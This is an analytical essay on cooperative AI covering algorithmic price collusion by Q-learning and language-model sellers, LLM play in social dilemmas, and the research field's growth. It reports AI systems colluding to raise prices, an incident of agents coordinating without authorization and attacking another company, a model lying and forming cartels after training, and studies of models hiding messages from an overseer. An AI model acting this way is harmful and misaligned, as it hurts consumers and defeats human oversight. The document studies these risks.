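The stations may not even need a contract. Economists call it *tacit* collusion when firms keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. The competitive level here is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, in which both stations charge the low price.

Suppose both stations charge the high price if their prices matched in the previous round, and the low price if they differed. A station that undercuts its rival earns 4, but in the next round both charge the low price and earn 1 each, after which they return to the high price. The undercutter earns 5 over the two rounds instead of the 6 it would have earned by keeping its price high, so undercutting is unprofitable as long as the station gives enough weight to the next round's profit.

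A program can learn such a rule by trial and error. One common method is *Q-learning*, in which the program keeps a table. Each row is a situation, such as the prices both stations charged last time, and each column is a price the program could charge now. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random. It then adjusts the estimate for the price it just charged towards the profit it earned plus the discounted value of the new situation.

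If a payoff in the next round is worth 0.9 of the same payoff now, and both stations follow the rule above, the correct estimates are:

| Prices last time | Charge high now | Charge low now |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | 30 | 29.2 |
| One high, one low | 25.2 | 28 |
| Both low | 30 | 29.2 |

Suppose one program's estimate of the value of undercutting after two high prices is 31, which is too high. The program tries it and earns 4, but its rival will now charge the low price, so the program's new situation is worth only 28. The test therefore gives a value of 4 + 0.9 × 28 = 29.2, and the program lowers its estimate. After enough tests the estimate falls below 30, and the program goes back to the high price. Its rival has learned in the same way that a low price is the best response to being undercut, and neither program needs a concept of a cartel, or even of a competitor, to learn this behavior.

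The programs might also settle on low prices, since always charging the low price is an equilibrium too. Finding out which prices they learn to charge therefore requires an experiment.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested Q-learning programs in a standard model of competing firms. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. A price cut set off a limited period of punishment, after which prices gradually rose again. The result held when the researchers varied the firms' costs, the level of demand and the number of sellers.

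The punishments matter because high prices can also arise without collusion. A program that hasn't yet learned that undercutting is profitable will also charge too much, and a better program would fix that. But if programs keep prices high by punishing price cuts, better programs could make the problem worse.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) later reused this market in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. Each unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price is 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. With 100 potential customers per round, moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price raises the two firms' combined profit by about 23 and costs the customers about 38 by the usual economic measure. So in this market the harm to outsiders is larger than the benefit to those who cooperate, which Dafoe and colleagues hoped would be unusual.

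### Criticisms of the early experiments

Q-learning is slow. A program that chooses among ten prices and remembers both sellers' last prices has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 estimates to learn. If it set one price a day, it would need almost three years to test each estimate once. Fish and colleagues report that critics doubted firms would accept such a long and costly training period, especially since competitors could easily exploit the finished program.

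The results also depend on details of the algorithm. Keppo, Li and colleagues note in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) that even a small change in how programs experiment can alter the outcome. Fish and colleagues mention research by Asker and others in which prices changed substantially when Q-learning programs were given the information that customers buy less at higher prices. A real firm would obviously include this in its program.

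### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known evidence from a real market concerns German petrol stations, many of which began to use pricing programs in 2017. The programs adjust prices using data such as past prices, competitors' behaviour and the weather. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied the stations' margins, the difference between the pump price and the wholesale price. Hammond and colleagues, who cite a 2020 version of the study, report that margins rose by 9% in markets with more than one station and by 28% in markets with exactly two. The percentage effect on pump prices was smaller, because the margin is only part of the price. If a station made 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase in its margin would add about 2 cents to the price.

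According to Keppo and colleagues, the study found that margins rose only where *all* the local competitors had adopted such programs. This makes it hard to argue that margins rose because the programs were better at predicting demand, since a station should then have gained even if it was the only one using a program.

Hammond and colleagues conclude that the results strongly suggest the programs learned to collude. But the programs may instead have followed a rule, written by a programmer, to match competitors' price cuts. If two stations' programs match each other's cuts within minutes, neither station can win many customers by cutting its price, so neither has much reason to try. Drivers would pay the same either way, but the German evidence is stronger for the claim that pricing programs can weaken competition than for the claim that they learn to do so on their own.

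### Language models as sellers

A large language model can set prices without a long training period, so the objection about slow learning no longer applies. In late 2023 and early 2024, Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 copies set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. In each round, a copy received both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous round. The researchers told each copy to maximise long-run profit, but didn't mention collusion or reveal that its competitor was a machine. The copies could communicate only through their prices.

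The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that the model shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability. The other reminded it that a lower price than the competitor's usually brings more sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level. The second version produced an average price of about 1.69 near the end of the runs, roughly halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The first produced even higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits close to the maximum. When the researchers asked copies with the first version whether undercutting a competitor increases sales, they answered yes every time, so the reminder in the second version drew attention to this fact without adding new information.

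To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues examined the models' notes. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, but nearly all of those were about avoiding one. The researchers then returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced a copy's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose again. This raised its price by 0.039 on average. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. These effects are small, but they show that the notes influenced the prices.

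Fish and colleagues say the models' behaviour is consistent with rewards and punishments, but the punishments look weak. Under the instructions that led to the highest prices, a rival's price cut of 10 cents was followed by a cut of about 1 cent in the model's own price in the next round. The same estimates imply that if the rival's cut were permanent, the model would eventually lower its price by only about 2 cents. These are averages, which could hide a sharper response to large cuts. But when the researchers paired copies with different instructions, the copy whose instructions mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more than its competitor. GPT-4 seems to have kept prices high largely to avoid starting a price war, which a more aggressive competitor could exploit.

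Newer models still do this. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had led to the highest prices. The average price was 1.79, and profits were a little less than halfway from the competitive to the monopoly level. Besides giving bad instructions, a well-meaning shopkeeper could also end up in this situation by trusting the model's assurances. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it told them it wouldn't.

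### More sellers, and different ones

A market with two identical sellers is close to ideal for collusion. Keppo and colleagues tested markets less suited to it, using DeepSeek-R1, a language model that anyone can download. They made some sellers short-sighted and made others "patient" by telling them to maximise profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
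| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

Most of this fits the theory of repeated games. A short-sighted seller cares less about being punished later, and a seller that can't see its competitor's past prices can't reliably tell when to punish. Two short-sighted sellers charged roughly the competitive price. Three sellers reached higher prices than two, but more slowly, and five never developed lasting collusion.

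The exception is the pair of different-sized models, in which the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Their difference in ability gave each a role. A regulator therefore can't assume that competition is safe just because firms use different models.

Fish and colleagues got a different result when they told GPT-4 that earlier profits were always better than later ones. Prices barely changed, and the model mentioned price wars more often in its notes. This is probably because the instructions still told it to consider profits over many rounds, whereas the short-sighted sellers in the other experiment had a much shorter horizon. Whatever the reason, a firm can't rely on one sentence in a prompt to make its agent compete.

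Sellers can also collude without fixing a price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language models running competing firms divided the market by specialising in different products, although they couldn't talk to each other. It also cites research on online platforms and sellers that separately learn to exploit the same weaknesses in customers' AI shopping agents. Using such an agent may therefore give customers little protection.

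All of these experiments are simulations. Airlines including Delta have begun to use generative AI in pricing, but Keppo and colleagues say it is too early for public data on the effects. Until such data exist, we can learn from the experiments which conditions make collusion easier, but not how much more people are paying for flights. The experiments also suggest some remedies. Regulators could stop competitors from sharing data, or look harder at mergers that would leave a market with three or four sellers. Hammond and colleagues also mention making sellers choose from a coarser set of prices.

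### Where the research came from

Economists and computer scientists were studying pricing programs long before anyone proposed cooperative AI. *Institutional AI* traces the subject to 1999 research on electronic commerce. Fish and colleagues cite a 2008 paper by Waltman and Kaymak in which Q-learning programs restricted output and so earned more than competitive profits. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) dates the concept of algorithmic collusion to about 2015. Calvano and colleagues had released a version of their paper by December 2019, a year before the workshop for which Dafoe and colleagues wrote theirs.

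The research on pricing would almost certainly exist without cooperative AI, and the citations support this. Dafoe and colleagues present the danger of collusion between pricing programs as a finding from economics and law, and Hammond and colleagues rely on the same literature for their section on markets. Fish and colleagues say a 2023 meeting on market design inspired their work, and they cite neither the 2020 agenda nor the 2025 report. They cite a paper on secret collusion that Hammond co-wrote, but only to make the point that an AI system's explanations of its own behaviour can be misleading.

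Researchers in cooperative AI have extended the idea of collusion beyond markets. Some proposals for making AI safe depend on one system checking another, and they fail if the two cooperate. In their paper on secret collusion, Motwani and colleagues tested whether a language model could hide a message in ordinary text that another model would find but an equally capable overseer would miss. Hammond and colleagues report that GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while the much older GPT-2 showed no such ability. The models did considerably better when they shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked.

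### Agents from one developer

In July 2026, large numbers of OpenAI's agents cooperated during testing in ways the company had not authorized, and attacked another company, Hugging Face. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes this as collusion between agents that were meant to act independently.

The 2025 taxonomy by Hammond and colleagues describes collusion in two ways. The overview places it in competitive settings such as markets, but OpenAI's agents weren't competing. They had one developer, and nobody wanted them to outdo each other, only to work separately. The report's fuller definition clearly covers the incident, because it includes any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, even between agents with compatible interests.

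The broader definition covers two different problems. Each petrol station would gain by undercutting the other if it could avoid punishment, so the stations need punishments to keep prices high, and an authority can break up a cartel by rewarding the first member to confess. Agents that want the same thing have no such temptation. They don't need to punish one another, and a reward for betrayal might not interest any of them. The economics of cartels therefore explains little about what happened at OpenAI.

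The incident may have been just a failure of alignment that happened many times at once. Anderson thinks the group made it worse, because some agents cited their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue and passed on useful discoveries. But he also points out that the agents who joined in may already have been looking for ways to cheat. On the evidence so far, "unsanctioned coordination", which Anderson also uses, seems better than "collusion", since it doesn't imply that the agents had been rivals.

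The incident is also some of the best evidence for the objection about dangerous skills. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that the agents deferred to one another partly because it had trained them to work as helpers under a coordinating agent. Developers would want this cooperative skill for any large task. Training agents to be tougher has its own dangers. When Anthropic trained its model Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude began to lie and form illegal cartels in a simulated business competition. Anthropic blamed the combination of that training and some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared in a later model trained without either.

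Anderson recommends that developers monitor agents with a different model, ideally from a different family, so that the monitor is less likely to fail at the same time and in the same way. The pricing experiments offer some indirect support. Prices fell when Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a different kind of program, but hardly changed when they paired it with a smaller language model.

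## Whether language-model agents behave as the theory assumes

Most of the arguments so far assume that AI agents have stable preferences and choose strategically. If they do, a researcher who knows the payoffs can predict their behaviour by finding the game's equilibria. But most of today's agents run on language models, which developers first train to continue text that people wrote. It isn't obvious that this training would produce agents that fit those assumptions.

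How much it matters that agents respond to their payoffs depends on what a researcher uses game theory for. Predictions depend on this assumption, since two drivers will lock their steering wheels, or two agents will undercut each other down to zero, only if it holds.

Designing rules requires fewer assumptions about how agents behave. A contract that makes cooperation the dominant strategy is supposed to work even if the agents are selfish and clever, and it may work just as well if they are kind. But it can fail if agents ignore incentives, as when two weaker models often refused to delegate to a mediator that would have helped them.

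Using game theory as a vocabulary hardly depends on whether language-model agents behave as the theory assumes. Two companies whose agents negotiate a price have mixed motives whatever happens inside the agents, because the profits belong to the companies.

### Fishing villages and ambulances

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test. In its simulation, GovSim, five copies of a language model share a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see each other's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double in number, up to the limit of 100 tons, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. The agents can each catch 10 tons a month indefinitely, which gives each of them 120 tons over a year. If four agents caught 10 tons each and the fifth took the rest, the fifth would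 get 60 tons in the first month and nothing afterwards. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models as agents sharing a resource. The best, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for twelve months in 53% of runs. Eight of the 13 models in the main results never did, and several of these caught all the fish in the lake in the first month, about 20 tons per agent.

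Piatti and colleagues think most of the models did this because they failed to work out the long-term effects of their actions. Selfish play could look the same, since an agent that expects the others to empty the lake does best to grab its share. But the models did much better when the researchers added a sentence about what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount, which would have told a player nothing new if it had already worked this out. The researchers describe the sentence as a prompt for moral reasoning, in which people ask "what if everybody did that?" However, the wording in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) includes the sustainable limit, so the sentence may have helped only by giving the models the result of the calculation.

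The driving experiment in the 2025 risk report, in which models trained on different countries' rules blocked an ambulance, is also hard to interpret. The models followed the rules they were trained on, whereas a strategic driver would have tried to predict what the other driver would do. But a strategic driver who couldn't find out where the other had learned to drive might have blocked the ambulance too.

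### The same models, nice and nasty

More recent results fit the theory closely in one experiment and poorly in another. In the first, Tewolde and colleagues found that models almost always defected in single-round dilemmas without added rules. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest model, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games. It sometimes recognised that one action was better whatever the other players did, but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

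Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, most of them lasting ten rounds. The prompts contained the rules, the history of play and a request for a choice, and used neutral letters in place of "cooperate" and "defect". In the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in single-round experiments.

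Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models cooperated about 70% and 57% of the time, respectively, in Affonso's games, but hardly ever in Tewolde and colleagues' single-round games. The extra rounds in Affonso's games may explain part of the difference, although in theory they shouldn't matter when both players know which round is the last. The instructions also differed. Affonso's basic prompts didn't tell the models to maximise their own points, so the models may have played selfishly in Tewolde and colleagues' games just because they were told to.

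The last round is a useful test because nobody can punish a player for defecting in it. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round, stayed above 54% through the ninth, and never cooperated in the tenth. It apparently accounted for this lack of punishment in the last round, but didn't extend the reasoning all the way back to the first. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10–20% for people.

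Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as valuable in itself, though he can't rule out that it doesn't reason backwards. I think habit is the simpler explanation. Across all rounds, Opus 4.6 played close to tit-for-tat, cooperating 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. If it didn't adjust for the end of the game, it would cooperate 57% of the time in round ten as long as about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round nine.

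The models also faced different opponents, which makes them harder to compare. The largest models played only against fixed programs, some of which always defect, and played each combination just once. Smaller models, such as GPT-5 Nano, also played one another. But GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2% of the time even after its opponent had cooperated, so the difference in opponents can't explain most of the gap.

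*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tests whether models behave like people. Studies of people report cooperation rates of 20–50% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Every model tested either cooperated far more often than that or never cooperated. Affonso found several models within that range, including GPT-5.4 at 48%, so the result evidently depends on the set-up.

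The benchmark also includes a public-goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared fund. People tend to start generously and contribute less over time. Only one of the twelve models clearly did the same. Of the eleven with complete results, seven contributed more at the end than at the start. A simple program that contributes when others do cut its contribution from 48% of its money to 7%, much as people do. Keeping everything is the best response in any single round, so most of these models moved away from the theory's prediction, while people tend to move towards it.

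### Does greater capability bring more cooperation?

In 2025, two groups of researchers reported that better reasoning made models *less* cooperative. They compared ordinary language models with "reasoning models", which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had each model play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma 100 times:

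| Developer | Ordinary model | Times it cooperated | Reasoning version | Times it cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 95 | o1 | 16 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | Flash Thinking | 3 |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 3 | R1 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | Extended thinking | 96 |

They also had GPT-4o reason in steps before deciding whether to contribute in a public-goods game. With 15 steps, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%. This is better evidence that reasoning itself makes a difference, because the model was the same each time. But Claude's results show that the effect isn't universal, and DeepSeek's ordinary model cooperated so little that reasoning could hardly reduce its cooperation further.

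*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer public-goods game in which seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. Each agent starts a round with 20 tokens. The game multiplies contributions by 1.6 and shares them equally, so when all seven agents use the same fund, an agent gets back about 0.23 of a token for each one it contributes. Agents can also join a group whose members can pay to reward or punish one another. Average contributions per round ranged from 13.7 to 18.7 tokens for ordinary models and from 5.4 to 12.6 for reasoning models.

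In one contrary result from the study, OpenAI's o3-mini contributed more at each higher level of reasoning effort (9.3, 11.1 and 12.6 tokens), yet its average payoff fell from 43.7 to 41.5 and then to 37. This was probably because the agents punished each other more, as each punishment costs one token and destroys three. At the highest level, they averaged less than the 40 tokens each would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. A high rate of cooperation therefore doesn't guarantee that a group is doing well.

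Later results make it harder to attribute defection to reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models without step-by-step reasoning defected just as consistently. They speculate that developers now train all their models on text that reasoning models produced. Affonso found opposite trends at different companies. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8% to 57%. Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70% of the time and its smallest ones about 40%. The developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than a model's size, generation or ability to reason. This suggests that cooperation depends more on training choices than on capability, and that customers can't assume an upgraded model will cooperate as much as the old one.

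Hammond and colleagues made a narrower prediction, that miscoordination would fade as AI improved but conflict and collusion might get worse. The evidence on miscoordination is mixed. Larger models did better in GovSim, and all 25 models Affonso tested were fairly good at coordination games. But GPT-5.2 often failed to choose the stag in Tewolde and colleagues' version of the Stag Hunt, even though hunting it together was best for everyone.

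*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tests groups of ten copies of a model in a task where agents lose nothing by helping others. Groups of o3-mini achieved 50% of the best possible result, while groups of the more capable o3 achieved only 17%. Across eight models, the correlation between general capability and performance was 0.16. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the study doesn't rule out that capability helps, though it does show that capability doesn't guarantee coordination.

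There is even less evidence on whether conflict and collusion get worse. In the pricing experiments, GPT-5.2 still charged more than the competitive price, but its profits were further from the monopoly level than GPT-4's were under the same instructions. This comparison doesn't support the prediction, though a single comparison can't establish a trend.

### Preferences or habits?

A game theorist can explain almost any of these results by changing the assumed payoffs, because experimenters control only the points and a player may care about other things. A model that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma may be making a mistake, or it may care about the other player. To test whether models have stable preferences, researchers must check whether the preferences that explain a model's play in one game also predict its play in another.

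Results for Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, show how such a test might work. In Affonso's games it cooperated 14% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 22% of the time after its opponent had defected. Affonso knows of no strategy that would explain this, but the pattern could arise if the model valued each of the other player's points at a fraction *w* of its own. In Affonso's Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. If the opponent cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* to the model and defecting is worth 5, so it should cooperate only if *w* is at least 2/3. If the opponent defects, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*, so *w* need only be at least 1/4. A player with a *w* between 1/4 and 2/3 would therefore cooperate only when the opponent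 defects.

The same model contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens in the public-goods game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran. For each token contributed, the contributor loses about 0.77 and the other six players gain about 1.37 in total, so contributing is worthwhile only if *w* is at least 0.56. A player with a *w* that high should always cooperate with a defector, but Llama did so only 22% of the time. No single value of *w* fits both results. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the model may have contributed partly to earn rewards from the others, and Affonso's figures combine several games. But it suggests that a simple preference inferred from a model's behavior in one game would poorly predict its behavior in another.

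Sensitivity to wording raises a similar problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes research by Lorè and Heydari that separates a model's grasp of a game's structure from its response to context, such as whether the other player is a casual friend or a diplomatic partner. If a model plays differently with a friend, that doesn't necessarily count against the theory, because people reasonably care more about friends than about strangers. The same is true if it plays differently because its principal has set a different goal.

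Multiplying every payoff by ten is a better test because, in theory, it should not change players' choices. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tests this in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with five models, ten payoff scales and five languages, and finds that the scale affects cooperation. The survey also describes a prompt that significantly improved coordination by having a model predict the other player's move before choosing its own, which a strategic player would do without being prompted.

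Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) offer a rival account in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They argue that people's sense of what is appropriate guides their decisions, and that it varies between friends, family and the office. They say the same standard applies to AI, since a comedy-writing assistant and a customer-service representative should behave differently. If language models work in a similar way, a model may defect when it recognises a textbook game, as textbooks recommend, but cooperate in a simulated fishing village.

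This fits some of the evidence better than equilibrium theory does. In GovSim, Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer who cared only about its own profit to a community of four GPT-4o agents. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, but in one of the more successful runs the others persuaded the newcomer to fish sustainably. They had no power to fine or exclude it, so their success looks more like teaching a custom than enforcing an equilibrium.

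But appropriateness is as flexible as preferences are. Almost any choice is appropriate in some context, so the theory predicts little unless we can say beforehand which context a model will respond to. The theory is also compatible with strategic play, which people expect in an auction. Affonso's models came close to the theoretical benchmarks in some auctions and other competitive games, even though they differed widely in social dilemmas.

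Leibo also helped run the Concordia contest, which tested cooperation in settings closer to ordinary life. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 teams submitted agents for the 2024 contest without knowing exactly which situations or partners the agents would meet. The agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike, and negotiated an alliance between villages. In some tests, copies of the submitted agent made up most of the group, and in others the agent joined a group of unfamiliar agents.

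The average score was 0.43 on a scale from the worst possible result to the best. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline the organisers called the "rational agent". The best agents differed from this baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion, which standard games like the Prisoner's Dilemma barely test. However, every agent ran on Gemma 2, a small model with 9 billion parameters, so we can infer little from the scores about today's leading systems. Smith and colleagues add that several teams' agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, possibly because the teams had tuned them too closely to those scenarios.

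Researchers who study complex systems often don't need to know what the agents want. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one malicious image could spread through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only logarithmically with the size of the network. If every infected agent infects one more at each step, it takes about 20 steps to reach a million. To explain this, researchers need to know which agents talk to each other and how easily each is fooled, but not what equilibrium they are playing. Hammond and colleagues also acknowledge, in a footnote to their 2025 report, that describing agents as "selecting" equilibria is contentious.

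### Will selection make agents strategic?

Game theorists can reply that today's quirks won't last. Developers train agents to score well, and customers drop agents that lose them money, so over time the surviving agents should behave more like the players in the theory. Tewolde and colleagues make a version of this argument, citing earlier research in which simple learning programs tended towards defection in single-round dilemmas. They doubt that niceness trained into models would withstand the same pressure.

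Their own simulation, in which users kept switching to whichever model scored best, partly supports this. Without added rules, the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, died out. But real customers mostly choose models for other reasons, such as coding ability. This may be why Google's newer models could become more cooperative despite intense commercial competition.

Selection doesn't always favour defectors, and its effect can depend on the language model. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which language models played a repeated social dilemma over many generations, and each generation could inherit successful strategies from the last. Cooperation among copies of Claude stayed at about 80–90%. Among copies of GPT-4 it began at about 70% and declined, and among copies of Gemini it was often below 60%.

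Which model customers prefer also depends on whether they are choosing individual agents or whole teams. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds of a public-goods game. In mixed groups, o1 earned more by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions. But all-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups. A company would therefore prefer o1 for a single agent that deals with strangers, but would do much better with GPT-4o for four agents that work together.

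The evidence that *training* makes agents more strategic is mostly indirect. Reasoning models often defect more than ordinary models, but the two differ in many ways, and developers didn't train the reasoning models to win social dilemmas. A more direct test would be to train copies of one model, rewarding some for their own score and others for beating their rivals, and compare how prone they are to conflict. Hammond and colleagues listed this among the questions still largely unanswered in 2025, and none of these later experiments tests it.

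## Whether game theorists took up the problems

How soon anyone answers the questions Hammond and colleagues left open depends on who works on them. Dafoe and colleagues wanted to draw in people who already studied cooperation. Game theorists include computer scientists who design auctions or write algorithms that find equilibria, economists who study markets and contracts, and political scientists who use bargaining models to explain war.

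The best evidence that game theorists took up the problems would be papers that start from a cooperative AI agenda and try to solve one of its problems, especially if their authors used to work on something else. Giving a workshop talk isn't enough, but university courses and regular conference sessions also count because they can continue after a founder loses interest. Sorting the 2020 paper's citations by discipline would help too, although a citation in an introduction may be only a courtesy.

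### Computer scientists

The programme of the first workshop, *Cooperative AI* (Graepel, Amodei and colleagues, 2020), lists nine organisers. They include Vincent Conitzer, Kate Larson and Sarit Kraus, computer scientists who had worked on game theory for years, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

Five months later, in May 2021, the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit concerned with the quality of life of future generations, committed $15 million to set up the Cooperative AI Foundation. According to the foundation's *Announcements*, its first major grant was $500,000 for Conitzer's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University, and the Center gave the lab another $3 million directly. Conitzer left Duke University to lead the lab, with his main post in Carnegie Mellon's computer science department. FOCAL ran a course on the foundations of cooperative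 AI in spring 2025.

A lab, a course and a steady supply of papers are clear evidence that game theorists took up the problems. But Conitzer was already interested in them, having worked on disarmament in games in 2017 and 2018. The money mainly allowed more people to work on such problems with him.

By December 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation had published a list of 12 grants worth about $3.1 million. FOCAL received more from the foundation and its funder than the other 11 projects combined. Most of the 17 people named on the list are computer scientists, and several, including Joseph Halpern, David Parkes, Ariel Procaccia and Michael Wellman, were already well known for work on game theory or voting.

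Some of these grants paid for researchers to apply their existing skills to problems from the agenda. Procaccia, who studies voting and fair division, received $233,264 to work out how an AI system should act for a group whose members want different things. One of his methods treats each person's ranking of the possible actions as a vote. Another multiplies people's payoffs together, as Nash proposed for bargaining, which avoids comparing the strength of different people's preferences. Halpern received $123,682 to define what it means for agents to share an intention, and to design ways for agents to reward or punish one another according to how reliably they signal their intentions.

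The author list of the 2025 risk report is also weaker evidence than it first appears. About a dozen of its 44 authors work on game theory, but Hammond and colleagues group the authors by roughly how much they contributed, and Conitzer, Larson, Parkes, Nika Haghtalab and Georgios Piliouras are in the last group, the advisers. Wellman, Caspar Oesterheld and Nisarg Shah are in a higher group, for major contributors. Seven of the 17 people named on the foundation's grants are also among the report's authors, so grants and authorship are not independent signs of interest.

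Regular venues are harder to find. The workshop ran again at NeurIPS in December 2021, and the foundation's *Cooperative AI Workshops* lists 35 papers from that year. Judging by the titles, fewer than ten were about bargaining or conflicting incentives, and more were about teammates, communication, or people working with robots, where everyone wants the same result. Dafoe and colleagues had argued that mixed motives were the neglected area, so their agenda only partly succeeded, even among researchers who came to a workshop named after it.

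The foundation has since put more effort into contests and training. A 2023 contest for agents that had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners received 672 entries from 117 teams. Tilli (2025) reports in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* that the foundation chose 16 doctoral fellows from 150 applicants in 2024. She also says it is too early to judge the long-term effect of many of the research grants. The foundation's *'Cooperative AI Summer School 2026' Event Recap* (2026) describes a five-day school in Toronto for 45 early-career researchers and professionals. These programmes could matter more than the grants to professors, because doctoral students are still choosing a subject. But it takes years to find out whether students stay in a field, and whether they would stay if the fellowships stopped.

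Game theorists in computer science have also reached similar questions through language models, which by mid-2024 were impressive enough to interest them even without a research agenda. In July 2024, EC, a leading conference on economics and computation, held a *Workshop on Foundation Models and Game Theory* (2024) at Yale. Its organisers were interested in language models as a step towards agents that cooperate or compete with people and with one another.

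### Economists

Economists took up one of the agenda's problems, collusion between pricing programs, before the agenda was published. None of the 17 grants that the Cooperative AI Foundation had published by July 2025 was for research on sellers that collude. This is consistent with the foundation's policy of asking whether the work in any proposal is "likely to be done anyway".

Most other links between cooperative AI and economics come from the backgrounds of individuals. Conitzer was a professor of computer science, economics and philosophy at Duke, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Vincent Conitzer*. Gillian Hadfield, who chairs the foundation's board, trained as an economist and a lawyer, though her post at Johns Hopkins University is in government and policy. Few, if any, of the 2025 report's 44 authors have their main post in an economics department.

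The organisers of the 2021 workshop promised speakers from fields including political science, economics and law, but five of the six invited speakers worked in computer science or AI. The sixth, Michael Muthukrishna, is an economic psychologist at the London School of Economics and spoke about cultural evolution.

The kind of conversation Dafoe and colleagues wanted has sometimes happened elsewhere. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, lists economists from Bristol and Carnegie Mellon alongside DeepMind researchers among the people involved in a competition on climate cooperation. It isn't clear whether the 2020 agenda influenced this.

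Economists may have had good reasons to wait. Those who work with market data had little to study, since Reid and colleagues found few businesses deliberately connecting agents even in mid-2026. Theorists had been writing about commitment and equilibrium selection for decades and didn't need a new field to continue. An economist who proves a theorem about commitment may help cooperative AI without having heard of it, so a search for mentions of the agenda will understate what economists contribute.

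### Political scientists who study conflict

James Fearon is probably the most prominent conflict scholar to have taken part. In his 2020 talk on the distinction between playing games and designing them, he pointed out that it has a much longer history in political philosophy, for instance in arguments about the state of nature. The talk is evidence of interest more than of a change in his research topic.

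Dafoe is the clearest case of a political scientist who did change topic. He taught at Yale and Oxford before he joined DeepMind, where he led work on long-term strategy and governance. But his move is weak evidence that researchers took up the agenda, because he helped write it.

Five years after the first workshop, the Cooperative AI Foundation was funding some conflict researchers to work on the problems. *Recent Grants Awarded by the Cooperative AI Foundation*, from July 2025, lists 639,830 Swedish kronor for Sophia Hatz, an associate professor of peace and conflict research at Uppsala University, who is developing ways to measure how good AI systems are at coercion. Her work addresses a concern in the agenda that skills such as making credible commitments help extortionists as well as honest partners. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute received another 373,000 kronor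 to study how interactions between AI agents could endanger international security, partly to make diplomats aware of the problem.

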